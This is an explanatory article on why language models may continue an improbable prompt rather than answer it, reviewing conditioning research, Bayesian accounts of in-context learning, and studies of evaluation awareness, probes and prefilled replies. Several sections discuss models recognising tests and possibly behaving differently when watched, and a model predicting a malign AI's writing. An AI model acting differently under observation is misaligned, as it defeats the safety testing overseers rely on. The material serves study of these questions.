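# Why language models may continue a prompt instead of answering it: failures of conditioning in base and fine-tuned models

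## How a language model is conditioned, and what can go wrong

A language model is a computer program that takes a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer string. To get an answer, a user therefore has to supply text that the answer would plausibly follow.

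Conditioning can fail when the supplied text is very unlikely to occur in the world, such as the opening of a finished solution to an unsolved problem. The best explanation for such a text may be that somebody typed it to get output from a model, and the first part of a prompt tends to be followed by more of the prompt. A small group of AI safety researchers developed this argument over 2022 and early 2023. They did not measure the failure, so their argument does not establish how often it happens.

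### Base models, fine-tuned models and prompts

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, much of it from the internet, with the single objective of giving high probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model. Most people only use fine-tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further, usually to act as assistants. This further training uses example answers or reinforcement learning, a method that raises the probability of outputs that score well.

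A base model is trained to produce likely text, and Steinhardt points out in *Aligning Massive Models* that the most likely response need not be the best one. People on the internet rarely write "I don't know", so a model trained on their text will often make up a fact when admitting ignorance would be more useful. Users of base models work around this by wording the prompt so that a good answer is a likely continuation. Anderson (2025), in *CS 333*, a university course on natural language processing, describes this as writing prompts that "disguise task of interest as a language generation problem". For example, someone who wants a French translation might type an English sentence followed by "French:", because a French sentence tends to come next in ordinary documents.

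Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning*, gives the formal version. Let x be a sequence of N tokens and π(x) the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. A condition c(x) is any constraint on the sequence, and conditioning means sampling from

π(x | c(x)),

which is the model's distribution restricted to the sequences that meet the constraint. A prompt is the special case where the constraint fixes certain tokens, for instance the first four words "Mary had a little". Fixing an opening is cheap, because the model represents π(x) as a chain of probabilities, one for each token given the tokens before it, as Treutlein (2022), in *Training goals for large language models*, spells out. The software puts the fixed tokens in place and samples everything after them. Jermyn's definition also covers a text that has to end with "happily ever after", though sampling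 from left to right cannot impose an ending so easily.

A prompt cannot impose every condition. For example, no set of fixed tokens is equivalent to "this text never involves violence". Fine-tuning can push a model towards such a condition, so Jermyn treats fine-tuning as another way of conditioning. Other conditions are easy to describe but hard to turn into a prompt. To prompt a model with a text that opens with the factors of a very large number, someone must first find those factors.

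### The model as a predictor of a camera

The formula doesn't specify how a model arrives at its probabilities. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine possibilities, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent. They then work out the consequences of one possibility, a predictive model that infers what state of the world produced its input text and predicts what text would follow.

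This picture comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues. In its example, a program predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the recording looks the same as if nobody had come, so a program that predicts only the recording gives the same output in both cases. To predict well, the program needs some representation of hidden states, which are parts of the world that the camera does not show (such as the thief or the wall the camera hangs on). It also needs a representation of how the camera turns some of those states into images.

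For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write, some of their writing reaches the internet, and a developer's software scrapes the pages, filters them and splits them into tokens. No prompt can condition the model on something that could not have passed through this process. Given some text, the model infers which states of the world probably produced it, then predicts the text that would follow from those states.

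Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the backward step with Hubinger himself. Suppose the text reports that he has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model with information that he grew up in the Bay Area would need another explanation, perhaps an earthquake. The two models would therefore continue the same text differently.

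Hubinger and colleagues do not expect a model to implement literal back inference. When a reader of the forum version asked how literally to take the idea, one of them replied that it is a "conceptual handle" for thinking about how a predictor might work. Words such as "infer" and "conclude", applied to a language model, are also shorthand for the way its probabilities shift with the text. Hubinger and colleagues do think the description plausibly fits the models of their day. They reject the narrower view that a model simulates only the author of a text, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. If a model's predictions also reflect the circumstances that produced a text, then for a prompt, those circumstances could include a person querying a language model.

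### Conditioning on a fact and on an observation

The vault also shows a limit of conditioning. A user would like to condition on the fact that the diamond is in the vault, but can only condition on the observation that the camera shows a diamond there. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of condition an observation conditional. Jermyn had already made this distinction in the comments under *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). Jermyn accepted conditioning on newspapers reporting that a laboratory has solved the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), but not on the laboratory having in fact solved it, because Jermyn saw no way to put that condition into practice.

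Hubinger and colleagues tested this on text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They gave it only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model began, "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem," and went on to give general advice about defining the system's goals and including ethical considerations. If the model had treated the heading as a fact, it would have continued with a solution. Its response was still a fairly good prediction, because a page with that heading, written at the time, would almost certainly not have contained one.

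Then they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same heading, where ARC stands for the Alignment Research Center. This time the model's output described a report that "presents a full solution" and listed what the solution would cover. The only difference was that the second prompt looked like a page from a source more likely to solve the alignment problem, or to claim to. They say they cannot tell which of these they got, because an article that claims to solve alignment may not be the model's best attempt at solving it.

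These two samples are only weak evidence. Each was the authors' first attempt, which rules out cherry-picking, but they ran the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. Text produced this way can be atypical. Treutlein gives the example of throwing a pair of dice, where seven is the most likely total on every throw but a long run of only sevens would be very unusual. Fine-tuning also makes the samples harder to interpret, because the cautious first answer might come from the model's training as an assistant rather than from an estimate of what such pages contain. The authors also tried davinci, a base model, which at temperature zero tended to repeat itself and recite memorized sequences, though they thought it also treated the heading as not very credible. Neither GPT-3.5 sample is a case of the prompt failure, since the model wrote an article under the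 heading both times.

### The failure

Somebody may have written a heading like that one after solving the problem, for an overconfident essay or an April Fools' post, or to get a solution from a language model. The genuine-text hypothesis is that the text arose the way it appears to have arisen, and the prompt hypothesis is that somebody wrote it to get output from a model. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the prompt hypothesis can become the more probable of the two when a text is sufficiently unlikely, particularly as training data very likely contains examples of what models wrote when prompted. The model could then predict what a person would have typed if the prompt had been longer, such as another endorsement of the supposed solution or a further instruction, instead of giving the solution. This is called prompt continuation. It doesn't always happen when a model identifies a text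 as a prompt, since the model could still predict what would follow if the text were real. Hubinger and colleagues argue that fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem, because users still have to put a question to a fine-tuned model, and the model could predict a longer question.

### From the forum posts to the paper

The argument grew out of a series of posts in the summer of 2022 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Hubinger had asked in a short note how people could use a language model that remained a good model of the world no matter what it was conditioned on. Jermyn's first post responds to that note, and Hubinger mentored the other writers. Jermyn and Treutlein then became co-authors of the 2023 paper. Because an overlapping group of collaborators wrote the posts and the paper, agreement between them adds little independent support.

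Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* does not make the claim. Its prompts have two fields, "Observations" and "Text", and the observations can be as extreme as one researcher, Alice, solving 47 open problems with machine-checked proofs. The post takes these observations as given and hardly discusses whether the model would treat them as true. It does discuss at length the suspicions of Alice, the simulated character, who may find her situation too convenient and conclude that she is in a simulation.

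Treutlein came closer in July, noting that a prompt that merely states that the year is 2030 is indistinguishable from a text that someone wrote in the present while pretending to live in the future. The odd text therefore has an ordinary human explanation that competes with the intended one, although the human is someone pretending rather than a user. Treutlein also recommended making prompts so similar to the training text that a model could not reliably tell them from new training examples.

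*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022), published the same day, describes the general problem that a world can satisfy a condition in a way nobody wanted. Its example comes from a Harry Potter fan fiction, in which a slip of paper sent back in time should carry a password but instead reads "Do not mess with time". The post then turns to simulated characters who detect that the model is in real use, for instance when they see the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to have factored. It does not discuss a model that takes its input to be a prompt.

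*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, September 2022) is the nearest precursor. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine a user who forges press statements, news articles and research papers about worldwide cooperation on alignment, and ends the prompt with the title of a survey of the resulting research. If the scenario is too unlikely, they write, the model "may start to disbelieve" that it came about naturally. The model weighs explanations as it does in the 2023 paper, but the alternative explanation in the post is that an AI has secretly arranged events inside the predicted world. One of the post's closing questions is whether a superhuman model would find the forged documents obviously fake, however much work went into them. The post does not raise the closely related possibility that the model would conclude the user forged them in order to query it. None of these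 posts includes the other half of the claim, that the model might go on to write a longer prompt. Among these works, the 2023 paper is the first to state the failure.

### How serious its authors think it is

The paper lists this failure under "Some minor challenges", along with the difficulty of getting real research instead of fiction and the case of a model that predicts its own output. The authors call these problems minor because they think them unlikely to lead to an existential risk, though they grant that the problems may cause trouble in practice. Their major challenge also concerns the source of an improbable text, which in this case is a powerful AI. This is worse because a model that predicts the writing of a malign AI might give the user something persuasive and harmful, while one that predicts a longer prompt wastes the user's time.

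They also call the failure a generic capabilities issue. It is very hard to get anything useful out of a model that only predicts what a longer prompt would look like, so developers will have to solve the problem to have a working product, whatever they think about safety. This seems right for the requests that customers send, but less convincing for the texts the authors had in mind, such as a forged record of decades of alignment research. Few customers send such texts, so a developer could sell a very successful assistant without testing it on one.

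The wider research programme drew little follow-up in its first year. Hudson (2024), a co-author of the earlier paper, reports in *The Case for Predictive Models* that reactions were mostly positive but discussion was minimal, and suspects that the paper's length was part of the reason.

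## Why an improbable text looks like a prompt

Hubinger and colleagues give no formula for weighing the prompt hypothesis against the genuine-text hypothesis, but the comparison is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(prompt | text) / P(genuine | text) = [P(prompt) / P(genuine)] × [P(text | prompt) / P(text | genuine)]

The left side is the posterior odds, which compare the two hypotheses after the model has read the text. The first bracket is the prior odds, the same comparison before the model reads it. The second bracket compares how often such a text occurs among prompts with how often it occurs among genuine texts.

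### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model assigns prior odds of 1 to 10,000 that a text is a prompt rather than genuine, and one prompt in 10,000 is the opening of a certain kind of research report, so P(text | prompt) is 10⁻⁴. If the report describes an ordinary result, P(text | genuine) might be 10⁻³. The posterior odds that the text is a prompt are then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻³, or 1 to 100,000, and the model should treat the report as genuine. If the report describes something extraordinary, P(text | genuine) might be 10⁻⁹, and the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of a prompt.

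| P(text given genuine) | Odds of prompt to genuine | Probability of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (ordinary) | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁹ (extraordinary) | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A genuine report of a solved problem exists only if somebody solved the problem or thought they had. A user can type the opening of such a report at any time, and has more reason to want one if the problem is still unsolved. So as the reported event gets rarer, P(text | genuine) falls but P(text | prompt) hardly does, which raises the odds that the text is a prompt.

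A low probability alone does not make a text look like a prompt. Any full page of prose or long shopping list has a minuscule probability as an exact string of tokens. But that probability is minuscule under both hypotheses, so the ratio between the two values can be unremarkable.

The prior odds matter as much as the text. A model whose training data contains more prompts and their outputs should start from higher prior odds. If the prior odds in the example were 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10,000, the break-even point would rise from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶.

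There may also be a limit to how improbable a genuine text can get. Hubinger and colleagues mention this in a footnote about a related worry. A model given unusually good alignment research could infer that other, unspecified parts of the world are different too, and that the whole field is further along. In the example, the genuine-text hypothesis would remain more probable only if this kept P(text | genuine) above 10⁻⁸.

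### Other explanations for the same text

The calculation so far allows only two explanations, but an odd text can have several others. It might be fiction, such as the first page of a novel about a mathematician. It might be a parody. Hubinger and colleagues observe that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would be a great title for an April Fools' Day post as well as a serious prompt. Another AI might have written the text, which becomes more likely as AI systems improve. An exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a machine had almost certainly played it. The observations might also come from a simulation inside the world, just as a video that subtly violates the laws of physics might come from an animated film.

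Other explanations, such as fiction, also take a share of the probability. Suppose there is one piece of fiction for every 100 genuine texts, and P(text | fiction) is 10⁻⁶. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives relative weights of 1 for genuine text, 10 for a prompt and 10 for fiction. Including fiction lowers the probability of a prompt from 91% to 48%, and that of genuine text from 9% to 5%. The improbability of the event is therefore stronger evidence against genuine text than for a prompt in particular. The model has to use the form of the text to tell a prompt from fiction. A heading with nothing under it looks more like a prompt, while a scene with dialogue looks more like a novel.

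### Why added detail can help or hurt

Hubinger and colleagues suggest ruling out fiction and parody by conditioning on more observations. For the alignment textbook, these could include the same post on several days, its absence on April 1, technical analysis from other people, reports from reliable news outlets and cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers.

An extra detail makes the prompt hypothesis less likely only if genuine sources include it more often than prompt writers do. If the extraordinary report, at 10 to 1 in favour of a prompt, comes with a long, dull bibliography of a kind that one genuine report in ten has but only one prompt in a thousand, the odds fall by a factor of 100, to 1 to 10. If the report instead assures the reader that the solution is complete and correct, as one prompt in ten does but only one genuine report in a thousand, the odds rise to 1,000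 to 1. Both additions make the text longer and less probable, but they shift the odds in opposite directions. A user who wants to convince a model will tend to add assurances, because they are easy to write and seem relevant.

The details that would make a prompt most convincing are often ones the user can't supply. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has found the primes, but anyone who had them could confirm them with one multiplication. A user who forges a news report from a future in which a new machine has factored the number can't include the real factors. If the user includes false ones, a model that multiplies them will detect the error.

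The user could also leave the factors out. This might do no harm, since a predictive model should fill the gap with whatever is most plausible. But Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model could treat the omission as evidence of a prompt if the missing information is exactly what would be hard to fake. The size of the effect depends on how often genuine texts omit the same thing. If one in five genuine reports leaves out the factors and every forged report does, the omission multiplies the odds that the text is a prompt by five. Three independent omissions of this kind would multiply the odds by 125.

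Having a second AI write the forgery doesn't clearly solve the problem. Hubinger and colleagues, discussing models that read their own output, say there is no concern if a model is better at generating realistic text than at distinguishing it from real text. They expect the opposite, because many properties of the world are easier to check than to produce, though they allow that generating may be easier for some classes of problem.

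A property that is easy to check in principle matters only if the model actually checks it. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it probably can't multiply two 300-digit numbers unless it can reason at length or run code. The RSA argument therefore applies mainly to very capable models. A weaker model might still detect a wrong date or an odd style, but experiments are needed to find out how often models detect constructed text.

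### From two hypotheses to one continuation

A model that is uncertain about the origin of a text doesn't have to choose an explanation before it predicts the next token. If w is the posterior probability of a prompt, and only two hypotheses are in play, the model's prediction is the weighted mixture

P(next | text) = w × P(next | text, prompt) + (1 − w) × P(next | text, genuine).

For the extraordinary report, w is 0.91. Suppose the report breaks off just before a proof. Under the prompt hypothesis, the next word has a 30% probability of being "Also" (the start of another instruction) and a 2% probability of being "Proof". Under the genuine-text hypothesis, these probabilities are 0.1% and 50%. The mixture gives about 27% to "Also" and 6% to "Proof".

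Once the software has picked a token, the model conditions on that token as well. If the token is "Proof", the odds that the text is a prompt fall from 10:1 to 0.4:1, a probability of 29%, and a second token that favours genuine text as strongly would bring the probability below 2%. If the token is "Also", the odds rise to 3,000:1. The model treats the token as evidence, like all the text before it, even though the model produced the token and so it contains no new information about who wrote the report.

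This is why a single output tends to follow one hypothesis throughout, even though the prediction for its first token blended the two. Over many samples, an exact mixture would follow the prompt hypothesis 91% of the time and the genuine-text hypothesis 9%, so a user who tries again might get the proof. At temperature zero, trying again would not help, because the software would choose "Also" every time, assuming no other word was more probable.

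Work on text generation describes the same kind of commitment. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" or "Billy woke up in a spaceship", where one word changes the rest of the story. The paper proposes that replacing a single token with a probable alternative can significantly change the outcome, but that most tokens affect only surface features. *Blink of an eye* (2025) develops a mathematical theory of "critical windows", the periods during generation when the possible outputs narrow to a smaller group, for example from any answer to a maths question to a correct one. Neither paper covers the distinction between prompts and genuine texts. There, the window should come early, because a further instruction and an answer usually differ within the first few words.

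### Whether trained networks infer in this way

So far the argument has assumed that a network's probabilities behave like the posterior of a Bayesian reasoner. The best-known case for this comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, who wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues propose that the model infers a hidden concept behind the text (here, the pattern of a short biography) and predicts by averaging over concepts:

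p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

This is the same mixture as before, with concepts in place of the two hypotheses. Each additional example provably multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by a factor that is on average below one, so as examples accumulate, only the right concept keeps any weight. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was among those in training. It also assumes that the training documents came from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that move between hidden states and emit a token from each. Finally, each example must provide more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples.

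Ordinary documents don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so a prompt made of such examples is improbable text. In the theory, the model still finds the intended concept because the joins between examples are unlikely under every available concept and so do little to favour one over another. An improbable text misleads a Bayesian model only when the model has another explanation that accounts for it much better.

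Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 synthetic documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and in one setting it was 60% for a 4-layer transformer (the usual architecture of language models) and 85% for a 16-layer one. In some settings a few examples made the network less accurate than none at all, possibly because the prompt's format was a distraction. In-context learning failed completely when the prompts came from concepts outside the training data. If this carries over to large models, the prompt hypothesis can gain weight only in a model that has learned something about prompts in training. Hubinger and colleagues expect large models to be more flexible, at least about AI authors. They think a model could attribute a text to a superintelligent AI without having seen any examples of one.

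The main challenge comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024). The paper's test uses data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a biased coin. A Bayesian predictor sees 50 tosses and gives the probability that the next one is heads. It then generates 25 tosses of its own and gives the probability that the one after those is heads. The predictor can't learn about the coin from tosses it generated, so the two probabilities must agree when averaged over many runs, a requirement called the martingale property.

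Falck and colleagues applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Most of the models passed when they generated 25 coin tosses (GPT-4 was the main exception), but deviations became more frequent at 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a synthetic clinical task in which each entry gave a patient's symptom and disease in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

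These results count against the view that language models carry out textbook inference on the data in front of them, but they do less damage to the prompt argument. The test assumes that the predictor starts from the premise that order is irrelevant, while a language model has to allow for lists that drift, stop or turn into something else. A predictor that applied Bayes' rule perfectly to all these possibilities could still fail the test. Falck and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model updates at every step the probability that it is continuing the data rather than, say, taking part in a dialogue. If the chance of going astray is 1% at each step, the chance of having gone astray is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100, so they kept most of their generated sequences short. The prompt argument also describes a model that updates its estimate of what kind of text it is reading.

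More recent experiments avoid part of this difficulty by training networks on sources the researchers built, so that the correct posterior is computable. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from three families of random sources without revealing which family had produced each sequence. The correct prediction is then a mixture over the three families, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After four tokens, two-layer networks were within 0.020 bits of this prediction, and four-layer networks were within 0.0052 bits in one run and 0.0025 in another. This is the closest experimental counterpart to weighing a prompt against genuine text, although the sources were artificial and contained nothing like a user.

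Feder and Urbanke also tested a network on sequences from outside its training family by secretly scrambling the token labels. The network kept interpreting the labels in the old way. Even after 1,024 tokens, its loss was about 2.31 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. The gap was 2.30 bits for the ideal Bayesian predictor, which also knew only the training family. The network followed Bayes' rule almost exactly, but its hypotheses did not include the true explanation, and more evidence could not add it.

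Natural language offers no such yardstick, because nobody knows the true posterior for a natural-language task. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) objects that earlier studies therefore cannot separate real Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorized templates. A companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), reports that internal states of production-scale models shift smoothly as evidence accumulates and correlate strongly with the uncertainty that Bayes' rule gives, but it explicitly does not claim that these models compute true posteriors for natural language. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) looks at behaviour and finds that a Bayesian model predicts how language models take on a persona as examples accumulate. Belief follows an S-shaped curve, so behaviour can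 change suddenly. The invented numbers above show a similar jump, from 1% to 91%, as P(text | genuine) falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹.

The prompt argument holds even if the inference is quite inaccurate. If a model's odds for the extraordinary report were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the probability of a prompt would be 50% or 99% instead of 91%, and the user would have a problem in every case. The argument does require that the model has learned what prompts look like and treats the rarity of an event as a reason to suspect a prompt. The experiments on in-context learning make this plausible but do not test it.

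A model might also make the comparison in words. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested the probabilities that language models state when asked. The tasks included playing twenty questions about animals and identifying invented proteins from experimental results. Without a reasoning mode, all five models strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence. On average, the probability they gave to the true answer ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian player. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer on the simpler protein problems when it was switched on. On problems with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run, but it did well once it could execute code.

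Stated probabilities are different from the weights implicit in a next-token prediction, so a model that states poor probabilities without reasoning may still weight the hypotheses sensibly when it predicts the next token. The protein task also gave the models every hypothesis and its prior probability. A reasoning model that reads a strange report would first have to think of the hypothesis that a user wrote it as a prompt.

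## Whether models can tell constructed text from genuine text

A model can only treat an improbable text as a prompt if it detects signs that the text is not what it appears to be. In an informal test, Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and varied the dates on them. The model often judged an excerpt inauthentic when it was dated after 2022, even if it had judged the same excerpt authentic with an earlier date and nothing else in the text pointed to a particular year.

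The results were inconsistent. The model could classify the same article as inauthentic when it was dated 2050 but authentic when it was dated 2100. It also accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterms dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterm elections, and an article about snow in New York dated to July. It apparently reacted to the year without comparing it with the rest of the article. Such a model would be of little use for detecting forgeries, because it missed even contradictions that take no calculation to find.

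Hubinger and colleagues give no counts and call the evidence preliminary and indirect. They are only weakly confident that GPT-3.5 interprets text about the future as fiction. They also removed the paper's example of adding a future date to a prompt, because further checks convinced them that the effect was not clearly real. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, since "inauthentic" covers fiction, parody and forgery as well as prompts.

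In another sample, text-davinci-002 wrote a bland article on the future of AI, and when Hubinger and colleagues had it predict the author, it answered "an AI writer". They infer that by the end of the article, the model assigned most of its probability to an AI having written it. The answer was correct, but it is only one output, and AI systems often write about this topic.

### Telling tests from real use

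Researchers have since measured a related ability much more carefully. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is a model's capacity to tell that its input is a test. Safety researchers study it because if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results reveal little about how it behaves otherwise.

These studies compare inputs from tests with inputs from ordinary use, such as requests for help with a spreadsheet, but both are prompts. A high score therefore shows that a model can detect an artificial scenario, not that it can tell prompts from text that people wrote for other reasons. Nor does it show that the model would continue a prompt instead of answering it, since a model can recognise a test and still answer it. The studies are still relevant to the prompt argument because detecting a test requires a similar step, inferring from the features of a text why somebody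 wrote it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Most are chats, and the rest are longer sessions in which a model worked as an agent, mainly on code. The researchers showed each transcript to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the likely motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. A transcript's score is the fraction of questions that the model answered with "evaluation".

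The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model did best in each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), and four open models fell between 0.78 and 0.81.

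AUROC only measures how well the scores rank the transcripts. In terms of Bayes' rule, it reflects how differently the model responds to the two kinds of text, but not the prior odds, so a model could do well on it and still call nearly everything a test. Li and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, because a question that mentions evaluation may raise every score, and raising them all equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The result would still be distorted if the question raised scores more for ambiguous transcripts.

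Some of the scores also reflect cues that have little to do with testing. In a side experiment, six models judged transcripts of real use that the six had produced. All six rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when it should have accounted for none because every transcript came from real use. The effect persisted when the researchers removed up to nine messages from the end of a conversation and had the judging model regenerate them. They attribute the effect mainly to each model's writing style, not to what its users had asked for. A filter that keeps only realistic-looking prompts could therefore select for a particular writing style.

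The answers also depended on the question. GPT-5.4 was shown transcripts from SWE-bench and GDPval, two benchmarks built from realistic work. On the same transcripts, it chose "evaluation" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation for the exchange, but over 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Presumably these tasks look like both practical work and benchmark items. The gap suggests that a model does not have a single judgment of a text that holds across questions, so the "probability of a prompt" in the earlier calculation may be less well defined for a real network than the formula implies.

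### When nobody asks

Li and colleagues regard direct questioning as an upper bound on the ability, because a model that can't make the distinction when asked is unlikely to make it unasked. They assume, but did not test, that models answer honestly. The argument about prompts depends on whether models make the distinction unasked, since users do not normally ask a model whether their own prompt is genuine.

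Some models themselves raise the possibility that a text was constructed. Li and colleagues trace the first report of this to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. During a retrieval task, the model speculated that some text had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". This is close to the inference in the prompt argument, because the model gave two explanations for out-of-place text and both involved a person putting it there. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the developer's report published alongside the model), which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

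Models now mention being tested often enough to interfere with safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case from an Anthropic system card of the same year. An outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

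In Heidari and colleagues' own tests, open-weight models rarely made such remarks. The researchers gave six models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and sampled three outputs for each prompt. GPT-5.4 then scored every output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to being tested). Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% of outputs scored 0. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to choose the lower score when in doubt, so these figures may understate how often the models showed awareness. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers have looked inside models for signs that they distinguish tests from genuine prompts.

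### Internal signals in base and fine-tuned models

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe combines these numbers into a single score using fixed weights. If the score separates two kinds of text, the activations contain information that distinguishes them, though the model may not use it.

Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was worded for a real user ("You are talking to a real user") and the other for an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along it. They tested the probe on 100 messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and 100 prompts from MASK, and repeated this with ten different samples. For all six models, the AUROC was above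 0.7 at the best layer, but it fell below chance at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models.

The developers of Olmo 3 publish the model at each stage of its training, so Heidari and colleagues could run the same test on the base models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The probe already separated the two kinds of prompt in both. The separation became much clearer after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and changed little after that. The probe's direction also shifted at this stage. The similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later versions was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one (1 means identical), while the later versions all had a similarity of at least 0.998 to each other.

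| Olmo 3 version | 7B outputs with any sign of awareness | 32B outputs with any sign of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

This matters for the prompt argument because whatever distinguishes the two kinds of prompt in a base model's activations must come from predicting text. But information in the activations need not affect the output. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's score for each prompt with the awareness score of the outputs, and found a correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model, about the same as for a random direction. In normal operation, then, the probe's score hardly predicts which prompts will lead a model to mention a test. The direction can still influence the output. When they added the "evaluation" side of it to the activations during generation, the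 average awareness score rose by as much as 0.7 points in the 7B reasoning model and 0.2 in the 32B one.

It is also unclear what such probes detect. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models internally distinguish tests from real use without being explicitly trained to, and suggested that they may readily identify current tests for deception as artificial. But benchmark questions usually look different from chat messages. Many are multiple-choice, for instance, so a probe could separate the two by layout alone.

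*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small fine-tuned model. Devbunova used four groups of prompts: benchmark questions, user messages, user messages that another AI had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark, which look like chat but come from a test. She trained one probe on the first two groups, as is usual, and another on all four. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation.

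| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe relied almost entirely on format. It responded to rigid templates and not to formal language, since it almost never classified user messages as evaluation when they had an academic tone but no template. The second probe did much better, so the activations contain information beyond layout, though it's less clear what that information is. All the chat-like test prompts came from one dataset and all the user messages from another, so the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets. Neither probe flagged any of 920 harmful requests from two collections that researchers use for safety tests, so neither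 had learned a general concept of a test.

This problem affects Heidari and colleagues' probe less, because they built it from statements about who the model was talking to, not from benchmarks. But they tested it by comparing MASK with WildChat, which differ in other ways besides their purpose.

Layout is a legitimate clue, but the prompt argument holds only if the model also treats extraordinary content as evidence that a text is constructed. A model that relies mainly on layout would accept a forged news report that looked like a real one, however extraordinary the events, and the failure would be rarer than the argument suggests. None of these studies ran the more direct test of giving a base model both passages from real documents and user-written prompts in the same format, while varying how extraordinary the reported events were.

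### Text inserted into the model's own turn

Other experiments test whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else put in its reply. In a practice called prefilling, developers write the beginning of a reply, or a whole earlier reply, and have the model continue from there.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced their answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether they had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, and they typically answered that it was an accident.

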